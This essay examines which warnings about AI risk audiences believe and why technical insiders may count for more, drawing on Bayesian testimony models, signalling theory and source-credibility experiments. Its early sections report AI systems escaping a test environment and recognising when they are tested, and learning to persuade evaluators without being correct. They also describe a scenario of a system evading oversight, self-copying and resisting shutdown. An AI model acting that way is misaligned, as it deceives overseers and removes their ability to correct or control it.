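# Whose warnings about AI risk are believed, and why insiders count for more

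## The people who warn about AI and what it means to be believed

Since at least 1960, people have warned that machines more capable than their makers could escape human control. Today the warning is about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the worst outcome it covers is human extinction. For decades it came mostly from mathematicians, philosophers and independent writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since 2023, many of the people giving it have worked at the companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google.

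Warnings about AI risk have stayed much the same, but their reception has varied a great deal. Many people think that those who build AI are taken more seriously than professors and philosophers, and that they should be.

### What the warning claims

The argument starts with companies' attempts to build systems that outperform people at most mental work, including AI research. A system that good at research could help build a stronger successor, which could then build a stronger one still. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

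Control is another problem, because engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing its goals line by line, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. A system is "misaligned" if its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

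Bengio and colleagues point out that the danger an AI system poses depends heavily on how critical the equipment around it is (a power grid, say), what resources it can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes for a general audience the scenario that worries researchers most, in which a misaligned system evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. The system might then cripple infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI to help design a pathogen, is a separate danger that speakers often include in the same warning.

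How far the argument applies to existing systems depends partly on the date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that the evidence did not allow a reliable forecast for later ones. By July, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment. That is far less serious than the end of civilisation, but it is the kind of event one would expect if the argument is right.

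### What p(doom) means

People in the field often express the warning as a single number called p(doom), after the notation for probability. It is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published figures range from almost zero to almost certain. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

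These numbers are hard to compare, because speakers differ on what counts as doom, when it might happen, and under what conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is larger, but it covers more outcomes and has no time limit, so he may well be less alarmed than Hubinger. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, says in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that he expects a permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment.

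The phrase "existential risk" is also ambiguous. It covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, but listeners may think only of extinction. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complains that people use the phrase for very different things. He thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, seriously. A pollster or headline writer could easily describe him as either worried about existential risk or dismissive of it.

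None of the p(doom) figures comes from a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In 2024 he put his own impression above 50 per cent, but lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 per cent to allow for other people's views. An insider's p(doom) therefore mixes first-hand knowledge with other people's opinions and a good deal of temperament.

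### Who gives the warning

Two questions separate the speakers: what they can see of the technology, and what they stand to gain or lose by talking about it.

| Speaker | What they can see | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee | Unreleased models, internal tests, colleagues' private opinions | Pay and shares that grow with the company; a public warning may cost them the job |
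| Former employee | The same, up to the day they left | Free of the employer's authority, though some keep shares; may gain an audience or a new career |
| Founder or executive | Models, finances and plans across the whole company | The largest financial stake; a warning may hurt the company, advertise its product or invite rules that burden rivals |
| Academic pioneer | The foundations of the methods, and often friends inside the companies | A secure reputation, which a mistaken alarm could damage |
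| Outside academic | Published research and released models | Grants and standing among colleagues |
| Philosopher or independent writer | Published research and public arguments | Readers, donations and a name that may rest on the warning itself |

A "technical insider" is someone who builds or tests advanced AI at a company, or did so recently. This includes most of the employees in the table and some of the founders. An "outside academic" is a university researcher with relevant training but no access to a company's unreleased models. Some people fit more than one row. Hinton is a professor who also spent years as a researcher at Google, which he left in 2023 to speak freely. Amodei is a researcher who became a chief executive.

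Working inside an AI company helps people describe current models more than it helps them predict the future. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, had worked directly with models that recognise when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of the work. An outsider could not have observed that in an unreleased model. But Coxon also said, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He was worried about the pressure to cut corners later, and his views about the end of the decade were forecasts, like everyone else's. Lambert goes further and argues that life inside a leading company distorts judgement. He describes a "religious energy" among the staff, and suspects that researchers who were right early about AI's progress now overrate their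 ability to predict what comes next. His evidence comes from his own conversations and those of his friends, so it shows little more than that the worry is reasonable.

Money is another complication, because a speaker's job title alone doesn't show whether they have something to gain. AI companies pay staff partly in company shares, which employees usually keep only if they stay for a set period (the shares then "vest"). Anthropic treats this as a possible motive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that its job interviews include a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

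### Four steps of uptake

Being believed is only one of the effects a warning can have. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines why officials notice and accept some warnings about approaching wars but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. It treats a warning as an attempt at persuasion, which can succeed in part. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) adds that a warning may combine claims about what will happen, why it matters and what to do, so its effect cannot be judged only by whether anyone prevented the disaster. Applied to AI, this approach gives four steps in the response to a warning: people notice it, believe it, endorse it in public, and act on it.

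Views and press coverage measure how widely a warning is noticed. Coxon's post passed 100 million views on the social platform X within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. All three were technical insiders, so a job at an AI company cannot explain the hundredfold difference. Lichtenberg credits timing, because by the spring of 2026 most Americans opposed data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, and the public was already receptive to bad news about the industry. View counts also include people who scrolled past the post or read it to mock it.

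**Believed.** To believe a warning about AI risk is to accept that the risk is real and roughly as large as stated, even if one doesn't expect the disaster to happen. Somebody who agrees with Hubinger that the chance of extinction is above 10 per cent, and would put it at 15, could reasonably tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely. Polls still come closest to measuring belief. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts this result with the public's calm use of chatbots. The poll measures belief in a claim but doesn't show whose warning, if anyone's, produced that belief.

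Endorsements, such as signatures and public statements of support, are easy to count. On 30 May 2023, AI researchers, executives and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. One of its stated purposes was to show publicly how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. A signature shows what a person is willing to say in public, but people who sign the same short text may disagree about nearly everything else. An individual endorsement can be more informative than a long list of names. Cal Newport, a writer on technology, found it more shocking that current Anthropic staff,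 including Hubinger, agreed with a former employee's claims than that the former employee had made them.

The evidence that a warning has been **acted on** is a law, a regulation or a change in how a company behaves. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the warning when he proposed a ban on superintelligence, but his bill would count as action by the state only if it passed. It is also hard to tell whether a warning caused an action. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict data centres in the summer of 2026, but electricity prices and local anger are a simpler explanation than AI risk.

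### Why a warning can stall

An audience may notice a warning but distrust the motive behind it. Meyer's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) observes that senior officials constantly hear warnings, typically along with requests for more spending, and have learned to look for the interest behind a claim. Many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing by a company weeks from selling its shares to the public. The blogger Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) replies that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei, for example, wrote a paper on AI safety with Christiano in 2016, before he founded Anthropic (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). That makes it hard to argue that he invented the danger to sell a product, though it does not show why he speaks about it as often as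 he does now.

People can also believe a warning without saying so. For years, politicians who talked about extinction from AI risked looking foolish, and employees who did so risked their careers. The Center for AI Safety said it kept its statement to one sentence partly because such concerns are difficult to voice. Polls and signatures can therefore differ in either direction, since some people believe the warnings but will not sign, and others may sign because their colleagues have.

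When people endorse a warning but do not act on it, the usual reason is that it gives them nothing definite to do. The 2023 statement named no policy. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious without telling them what to do next. Meyer found that decision-makers respond better to warnings that come with practical options, but that experts lose credibility when they recommend something that looks politically impossible. People who warn about AI face both pressures, because the remedy that matches the size of the danger they describe, a halt to the most advanced development, is the one that governments and companies find hardest to accept.

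The steps also need not come in order. Hubinger's endorsement brought Coxon's post much more attention. Economists call one version of this process an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether the speaker is right. People can also act on a warning before they believe it. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and a government that thinks extinction improbable may still decide that a small chance of it justifies a law.

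The common view about insiders combines three claims, and each could be false on its own. The first is that audiences believe technical insiders more than outside academics and philosophers when both make the same claim. The second is that they do so because of factors such as an insider's access to unreleased models or the money an insider gives up, and not because of timing, fame or a larger platform. The third is that access and sacrifice make a warning more likely to be true, and by enough to justify the extra belief.

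## How far a warning should move someone who cannot check it

Most people who hear a warning about AI cannot run tests on an unreleased model, and few have time to read the research. They have to decide how far to rely on the speaker's word, which philosophers call testimony. Probability theory shows which facts about a speaker matter and how much difference each could make, though it can't settle how far to rely on any real speaker.

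### A warning as evidence

A warning is good evidence if people would be much more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability of the same warning if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, then gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

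The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the listener's odds before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards.

Suppose a listener sees a 10 per cent chance that AI companies' present methods will fail to control much more capable systems. The table shows how a warning from each of three speakers would change that figure. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such people warn when the methods will fail or when they will work.

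| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 10 per cent becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical insider who loses by warning | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 53 per cent |
| Executive who may gain by warning | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 14 per cent |
| Sincere philosopher without access | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 18 per cent |

For the insider, odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 10 become 10 to 9, which is a probability of 10 in 19.

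The insider is the least likely of the three to warn, even when the danger is real. Staff who see a problem may keep quiet to protect a job or avoid a quarrel with colleagues. But the same pressures discourage almost anyone from warning about a danger they don't believe in, so false alarms are rare. The executive warns readily whether or not the danger is real, because a warning can also be good for business. The philosopher has no such motive, but published arguments read much the same in either case, so a philosopher without inside access would see little in a safe world to make them stop warning.

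Access and competence matter because they make what a speaker says depend more on the facts. An insider who misread internal tests would raise more false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm rose from 0.03 to 0.10, the likelihood ratio would fall to 3, and the listener would end at 25 per cent instead of 53. The case for believing the insider therefore depends on the chance of a false alarm, which is small and very hard to observe. That chance should also be larger for a forecast than for a report on current models.

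The listener's initial estimate of the risk matters too. The same insider would move someone who began at 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and someone who began at 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. So two people can hear the same warning, trust the speaker equally and still disagree afterwards.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to numbers of this kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They regard such estimates as speculation presented as measurement. Their argument covers forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events in systems that are not purely physical. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies that numerical forecasts at least let other people track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason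 not to treat 53 per cent as anybody's correct answer. It matters less for comparing speakers, because a warning with a ratio of 10 should move a listener more than one with a ratio of 1.5, whatever the listener's initial estimate.

### Advice against the adviser's own interest

The insider in the table gives testimony against interest, a statement that harms the speaker's own money, career or side. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled a decision maker who relies on imperfect advice and found that a rational one should sometimes prefer biased advisers, even when their advice is no cheaper. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the model to foreign policy and explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to harm in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

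Suppose a government would restrict AI only if it thought the danger more likely than not, and it starts at 10 per cent. A neutral adviser warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. That adviser's warning raises the government's estimate to 31 per cent, which is too low to change its decision. The insider would miss 70 per cent of real dangers, compared with the neutral adviser's 20 per cent, but a warning from the insider would raise the estimate above 50 per cent and lead the government to restrict AI.

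The drawback is that an insider's silence is hard to interpret. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that if hearing a message would raise an estimate, not hearing it must lower the estimate. One insider's silence lowers the listener's estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to about 7. The silence of a thousand insiders would seem to prove safety only if each decided separately whether to speak, which is unlikely when they share an employer.

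An adviser's bias can also make a warning useless. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, build on Calvert's work with a model in which a policy maker leans towards a project and the adviser knows its true value. For illustration, say a government values an AI project at 4 plus an unknown amount between −10 and 10. A critic who values it at −5 plus the same unknown amount will object unless that amount is above 5. The government learns from the objection only that the amount is between −10 and 5, or −2.5 on average. The project still looks worth 1.5, so the government goes ahead. An adviser who shares the government's enthusiasm objects only if the amount is below −4. The average is then −7, which is low enough for the government to stop the project.

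The government in this example may be rational to ignore the critic's objection, even though the critic is honest and fully informed. Longstanding opponents of AI are in much the same position with a government that wants the technology. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, similarly find that only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable. On this reasoning, an AI enthusiast who turns pessimist should move an audience more than someone who was always pessimistic.

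People whose job is to worry about safety face a related difficulty, because everyone expects them to warn. In *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, Fang and Stone ask how the World Health Organization can raise a credible alarm if governments assume that it favours extreme precautions. In their model, it can do so when the local experts who would take over the decision are likely to be even more extreme. The organisation would rather not empower them, so it sounds the alarm only if it believes there is a crisis. By analogy, a safety researcher who opposes a total halt to AI development, but gives a public warning knowing that it will help the campaign for one, is more credible than a researcher who wants the halt.

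A listener should not always choose the adviser with the purest motives, since an executive may know far more than an outside academic whose interests match the public's. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who faces a similar choice. The leader sometimes does best to keep the better-informed adviser and drop the aligned one, but should switch to the aligned adviser once the informed one's bias is large enough.

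### What a sacrifice proves

Resigning from a well-paid job is a costly signal, an act too expensive for someone who did not mean what they said. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which studies employers who cannot tell which applicants would be productive. Education can separate the applicants, even if it teaches them nothing, provided it costs the productive ones less. In Spence's example, employers pay a wage of 2 to applicants they believe are more productive and 1 to the others. A unit of education costs a less productive person 1 and a more productive person 0.5. If employers require between one and two units for the higher wage, only the more productive applicants gain by getting that education.

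Giving up shares can also show that an employee's warning is sincere. Suppose that public attention is worth $1 million to anyone who gives a dramatic warning. An employee who privately thinks AI is safe loses the full value of any shares they give up. A sincere colleague, who sees an even chance that a catastrophe will make the shares worthless, values them at half their market price. If giving a warning means giving up shares with a market value between $1 million and $2 million, only the sincere employee will do it. Below $1 million, the other employee would also do it for the attention, and above $2 million, neither would.

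Spence requires the sacrifice to be easier for sincere people than for insincere ones, and this condition can fail. Giving up shares is also easy for people who are already rich, have a better offer elsewhere, or meant to leave anyway. The sum an employee forfeits, as Coxon did, therefore has to be compared with what they kept and what they moved on to. Spence also counts time and psychological strain as costs, so a warning can be a large sacrifice for someone who loses no money.

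Even a perfect signal of sincerity does not rule out honest mistakes. Suppose that 0.01 of the insider's 0.03 chance of a false alarm comes from people who want attention and 0.02 from people who are wrong. A sacrifice that ruled out all the attention-seekers would raise the ratio from 10 to 15 and the listener's estimate from 53 to about 63 per cent. If every false alarm came from honest error, the sacrifice would change neither figure.

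### When several insiders agree

How much a second insider's warning adds depends on whether the two insiders reached their views separately. If they did, their likelihood ratios multiply to 100, and the 10 per cent rises to about 92 per cent. But the second warning could also add nothing. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a philosophical study of how laypeople can choose between authorities, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement adds no further evidence, even if the guru is very reliable.

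Goldman uses the same Bayesian rule to prove, more generally, that a second expert's agreement adds to the evidence from the first expert's opinion only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A blind follower fails this test, and so does someone who agrees with a colleague 40 per cent of the time whether the colleague is right or wrong. To add evidence, the second expert needs either a separate way of reaching the conclusion, such as their own experiment, or a habit of testing a colleague's reasons and rejecting bad ones.

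Staff at AI companies often share training, friends and reading, so their warnings may not be independent. An insider who came to fear extinction by reading Bostrom's books, and has seen nothing at work that bears on it, is repeating Bostrom's opinion with the prestige of a better-known employer. Insiders who examined different models, or who joined as sceptics and changed their minds after seeing test results, are much closer to being independent sources.

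Recruitment makes agreement even harder to interpret. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful have more reason to join a company that is building it, and a company with a public commitment to safety will attract people who already worry. Suppose that 10 per cent of qualified researchers believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and that they are five times as likely as the others to join such a company. About 36 per cent of its staff would then hold the belief before they had learned anything from inside access. Surveys can show how common a belief is inside a company, but finding out whether access changed people's minds requires comparing what they thought before they arrived with what they think now.

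Selection might also lead a listener to underestimate the concern. Researchers who consider the work too dangerous may refuse to join, and those who become alarmed may leave. Goldman warns that outsiders will struggle to detect distortions that affect an entire research community, such as a temptation to overstate findings to win funding. Outsiders will also struggle to detect this selection, because a company's staff cannot tell them what the people who stayed away would have said.

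A large workforce also makes a false warning likely by chance alone. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of issuing a public warning when there is no danger. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one false warning is about 99 per cent. The news that somebody at the company has warned the public is therefore almost worthless as evidence, however eloquent or well placed that person is.

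This is consistent with the 53 per cent in the table, which applies to an insider whom the listener picked before knowing whether they would speak. Real audiences usually hear about insiders because they have spoken.

The share of staff who warn is more informative. If each of 5,000 employees has a 1 per cent chance of warning when the danger is real and a 0.1 per cent chance when it is not, a listener should expect about 50 warnings in a dangerous world and 5 in a safe one. Twenty or more warnings would then favour danger, and fewer would favour safety. That cut-off is not suitable for practical use, because it assumes that employees act independently, and one resignation can prompt others. Still, a listener who wants to learn from insiders should ask how many people had relevant access and how many of them gave the same warning, before asking whose warning was most memorable.

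### Choosing between experts

Experts also contradict each other, as Hinton and LeCun do about extinction. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge between them: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Someone who cannot follow the technical details can still learn from an exchange of arguments between experts. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves the main ones unanswered, the listener has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman adds that speed and polish are poor guides, because trained debaters have both. Television interviews with people who warn about AI mostly show how polished the speakers are. A long written exchange, in which each side has to answer the other's best point, is a fairer test of who knows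 more.

Because agreement has the weakness described above, the larger camp isn't always more credible. Goldman observes that a smaller group of reliable and independent experts may outweigh a larger group that takes its views from a few leaders. Counting signatures on open letters can therefore mislead, whichever side collected them.

Credentials are assessments by other experts, and they help most in deciding whether a claim deserves a hearing. In the forum discussion *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, one participant thought Hinton's concern was mainly evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly", rather than evidence that the worry is correct. Others said that Hinton's opinion had hardly changed their own but was useful for persuading the public. Both reactions make sense, because someone who dismissed the subject as science fiction learns a lot from a Nobel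 laureate's concern, while a researcher who already knows Hinton's arguments learns very little. One commenter suggested that Hinton might have seen more advanced models inside Google, which would justify a larger change of mind, but this was only a guess.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 review of studies of cancer drugs. Non-profit organisations' studies reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for studies funded by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. By the same reasoning, a listener should discount both reassurance from people whose shares depend on AI and alarm from people whose donations or readership depend on it. Most prominent speakers on AI risk have some such interest, so taking interests into account usually weakens both sides' testimony and seldom shows which side to believe.

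Track records are potentially the best evidence. Goldman's example is a prediction that an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on a certain date in 2130. Only an astronomer can judge it today, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. Warnings of extinction cannot build up such a record, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. Listeners can instead check intermediate predictions, such as when AI will reach a given ability or whether a model will deceive its testers. Success at these is a good sign, though someone who is excellent at predicting AI's abilities may still be poor at predicting how society will respond to them.

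*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that laypeople have little chance of settling an expert dispute themselves, but argues that judging the experts' reliability won't dependably give them a better-justified opinion either. AI risk looks like a hard case for Goldman's method because the experts lack track records and every side has interests at stake. A listener who applies all five tests honestly may end up only slightly less uncertain.

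### Whether building AI makes someone an expert on its effects

Knowing how to build a technology is different from knowing what it will do to the world. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack either the evidence or the skill to interpret it. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, which medical trials did not support. His fame made the error more harmful. An AI engineer who forecasts the end of civilisation might also be judging a question outside their expertise, and their reputation might make people more likely to believe them.

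Narayanan and Kapoor make the case for this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from three later stages, which are product development, adoption by firms and people, and the wider social process by which adoption spreads. They think AI's effects depend heavily on these later stages, which may require changes in laws, norms and the structure of firms, and which move slowly where safety is at stake. If they are right, a researcher who watches models improve every month sees the fastest part of the process very well but has a poor view of the rest.

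Nobody else has the full set of skills needed to check the warning. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or techniques from several fields, as the extinction of the dinosaurs draws on geology, climatology and palaeontology. Whether AI will escape human control is plainly such a question, since it involves machine learning, computer security, economics and politics. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves computer scientists and have few specific arguments about AI's possible social consequences. People who confidently offer reassurance are therefore as open to the charge of trespassing outside their expertise as people who confidently raise the alarm.

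Philosophers also disagree about how strictly experts should keep to their own fields. Watson (2022) defends the idea of "epistemic neighbors", whose expertise extends into adjoining fields. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than critics allow, but that outsiders must also know when and to whom to defer. By that standard, an engineer who has studied how earlier technologies spread and takes economists' objections seriously deserves more attention than one who treats economics as a detail.

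Some of the disputed premises are technical, and insiders have an advantage in judging them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that developers can keep risk low by controlling a system without aligning its goals. People who train models and try to contain them have direct evidence on both. Another response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, applies the track-record test and argues that events have already falsified, or soon will, some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion.

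The objection therefore reduces the weight of an insider's warning without removing it, and the Bayesian model can show by how much. Suppose disaster requires both a technical failure, which the listener puts at 20 per cent, and a social failure to contain it, which the listener puts at 50 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, as before. An insider's warning with a likelihood ratio of 10 on the technical part alone raises that part to about 71 per cent and the chance of disaster to about 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if the ratio applied to disaster as a whole. Further agreement among engineers can't raise the chance of disaster above 50 per cent, because their work doesn't reveal whether society would contain the failure.

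### When an argument needs no trust

A philosopher's lack of access matters only if the listener has to take the philosopher's word. Goldman distinguishes trusting a speaker who argues impressively from accepting a conclusion because the listener can see that the premises are true and support it. In the second case, the speaker's job, motives and sacrifices are irrelevant.

One well-known argument about AI starts from the claim that a system pursuing almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the system off. Anyone can check that step by thinking about it, and an engineer's endorsement hardly makes it stronger. But a conclusion about real AI also requires the premise that companies' training methods produce systems which pursue long-term goals consistently enough for the step to apply. Thinking alone cannot settle that. Goldman calls such claims "esoteric",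 meaning that a layperson is not in a position to judge whether they are true.

Laypeople should be somewhat cautious even about the part of a warning they can check, because they may not know the counterarguments, and an argument that looks valid can fail for a reason any specialist would spot. The best protection is to read a capable opponent, after which the listener depends much less on the speaker's honesty. A listener who has accepted the argument should not count it again whenever another philosopher or insider repeats it.

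Insiders can help listeners most with the esoteric premises. An employee who reports that an unreleased model deceived its testers is asking listeners for trust, so the points above about motive and independence apply. If the employee publishes the test in enough detail for outsiders to run it on a model they can use, other people can check the result, and it no longer matters much who found it first.

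## Experiments on who persuades

To test whether audiences believe technical insiders more than outsiders who give the same warning, researchers can give identical text to similar groups of people, change only the name attached to it, and compare how far opinions move. Everyday observation can't isolate the effect of a speaker's job, because real speakers differ in many other ways. Psychologists have run such experiments since the mid-twentieth century, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI.

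### The same text under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students four short articles on topics of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article came in two versions, which used nearly the same facts but reached opposite conclusions. Some students saw a trusted name at the end of an article and others saw a distrusted one. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. They provided 244 readings, half with a trusted name and half with a distrusted one.

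About 94 per cent of students rated Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as trustworthy. Only 1 per cent rated Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, that way. The table gives the percentage of readings after which a student moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the percentage after which a student moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted name | Net change | Distrusted name | Net change |
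|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of antihistamines without prescription | New England Journal of Biology and Medicine | 22.6 | Popular picture magazine | 13.3 |
| Atomic submarines | Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0 | Pravda | 0.0 |
| Steel shortage | Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board | 22.9 | Right-wing columnist | −3.8 |
| Future of cinemas | Fortune magazine | 12.9 | Film-gossip columnist | 16.7 |
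| All topics | | 23.0 | | 6.6 |

With all topics pooled, trusted names produced a net 28 changes of opinion in 122 readings and distrusted names produced 8, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Each topic had only about 30 readings per name, so the gossip columnist's small lead over Fortune means very little.

The names made little difference to what the students learned. They answered 84 per cent of factual questions correctly when the article carried a trusted name and 82 per cent when it carried a distrusted one. This suggests that people can understand a warning and still not believe it.

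Students' existing opinions affected their judgments about as much as the name on the article did. Students who already agreed with an article judged its conclusion justified in 72 per cent of cases when it carried a trusted name and 51 per cent when it carried a distrusted one. Among those who had disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50 and 37 per cent.

Four weeks later the advantage had gone. The net change had fallen from 23 to about 12 per cent for trusted names and risen from 7 to about 14 per cent for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise the "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss suggest that students remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with its source, so their reason for rejecting it faded. They did not expect this to happen when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that thinking of the issue brings the speaker to mind. Yudkowsky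 may be tied to human extinction in this way. Distrust of a famous pessimist could then last much longer than distrust of a Pravda article about submarines. An insider's advantage might also last longer than Oppenheimer's did if news reports keep repeating where the insider worked.

The experiment is weaker evidence about AI insiders than its fame might suggest. Oppenheimer had built atomic technology, so he resembles a technical insider, but he was compared with the newspaper of a hostile government. The difference in most people's trust between an AI engineer and a computer science professor is much smaller. The experiment also included no anonymous articles, so it can't show whether trusted names made articles more persuasive or distrusted names made them less so. If the same pattern holds for AI, insiders may be no more persuasive than an anonymous text, and philosophers may be less persuasive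 than one.

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of studies, broadly supports the main finding that credible sources generally persuade more than less credible ones. It also finds that credibility can become a liability under some conditions.

### How audiences judge motives

A speaker's credibility combines competence and honesty, and technical insiders can score high on one and low on the other. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments that varied the two separately. People were asked to value hypothetical used cars, sometimes after seeing an estimate from someone who had examined the car. These examiners varied in mechanical expertise, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. An executive who warns about AI is rather like an expert mechanic who is friends with the seller.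 The mechanic knows the car, but the buyer has to decide how much to adjust the estimate because of the friendship.

A speaker can overcome suspicion by arguing against their own interests. In 1966 the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had a criminal and a prosecutor argue for or against their own interests. A criminal who called for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. People wouldn't normally consider a criminal a credible source, so the experiment suggests that audiences respond to testimony against interest, as they should according to the theory, and may do so even when they have a low opinion of the speaker.

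Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at what listeners infer in such cases, in an experiment described in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978). Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk permanent damage to the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that the lawyer had worked with industry, and others that the lawyer had worked with environmental groups. In some versions the lawyer spoke to company workers, and in others to environmentalists and tourism businesses.

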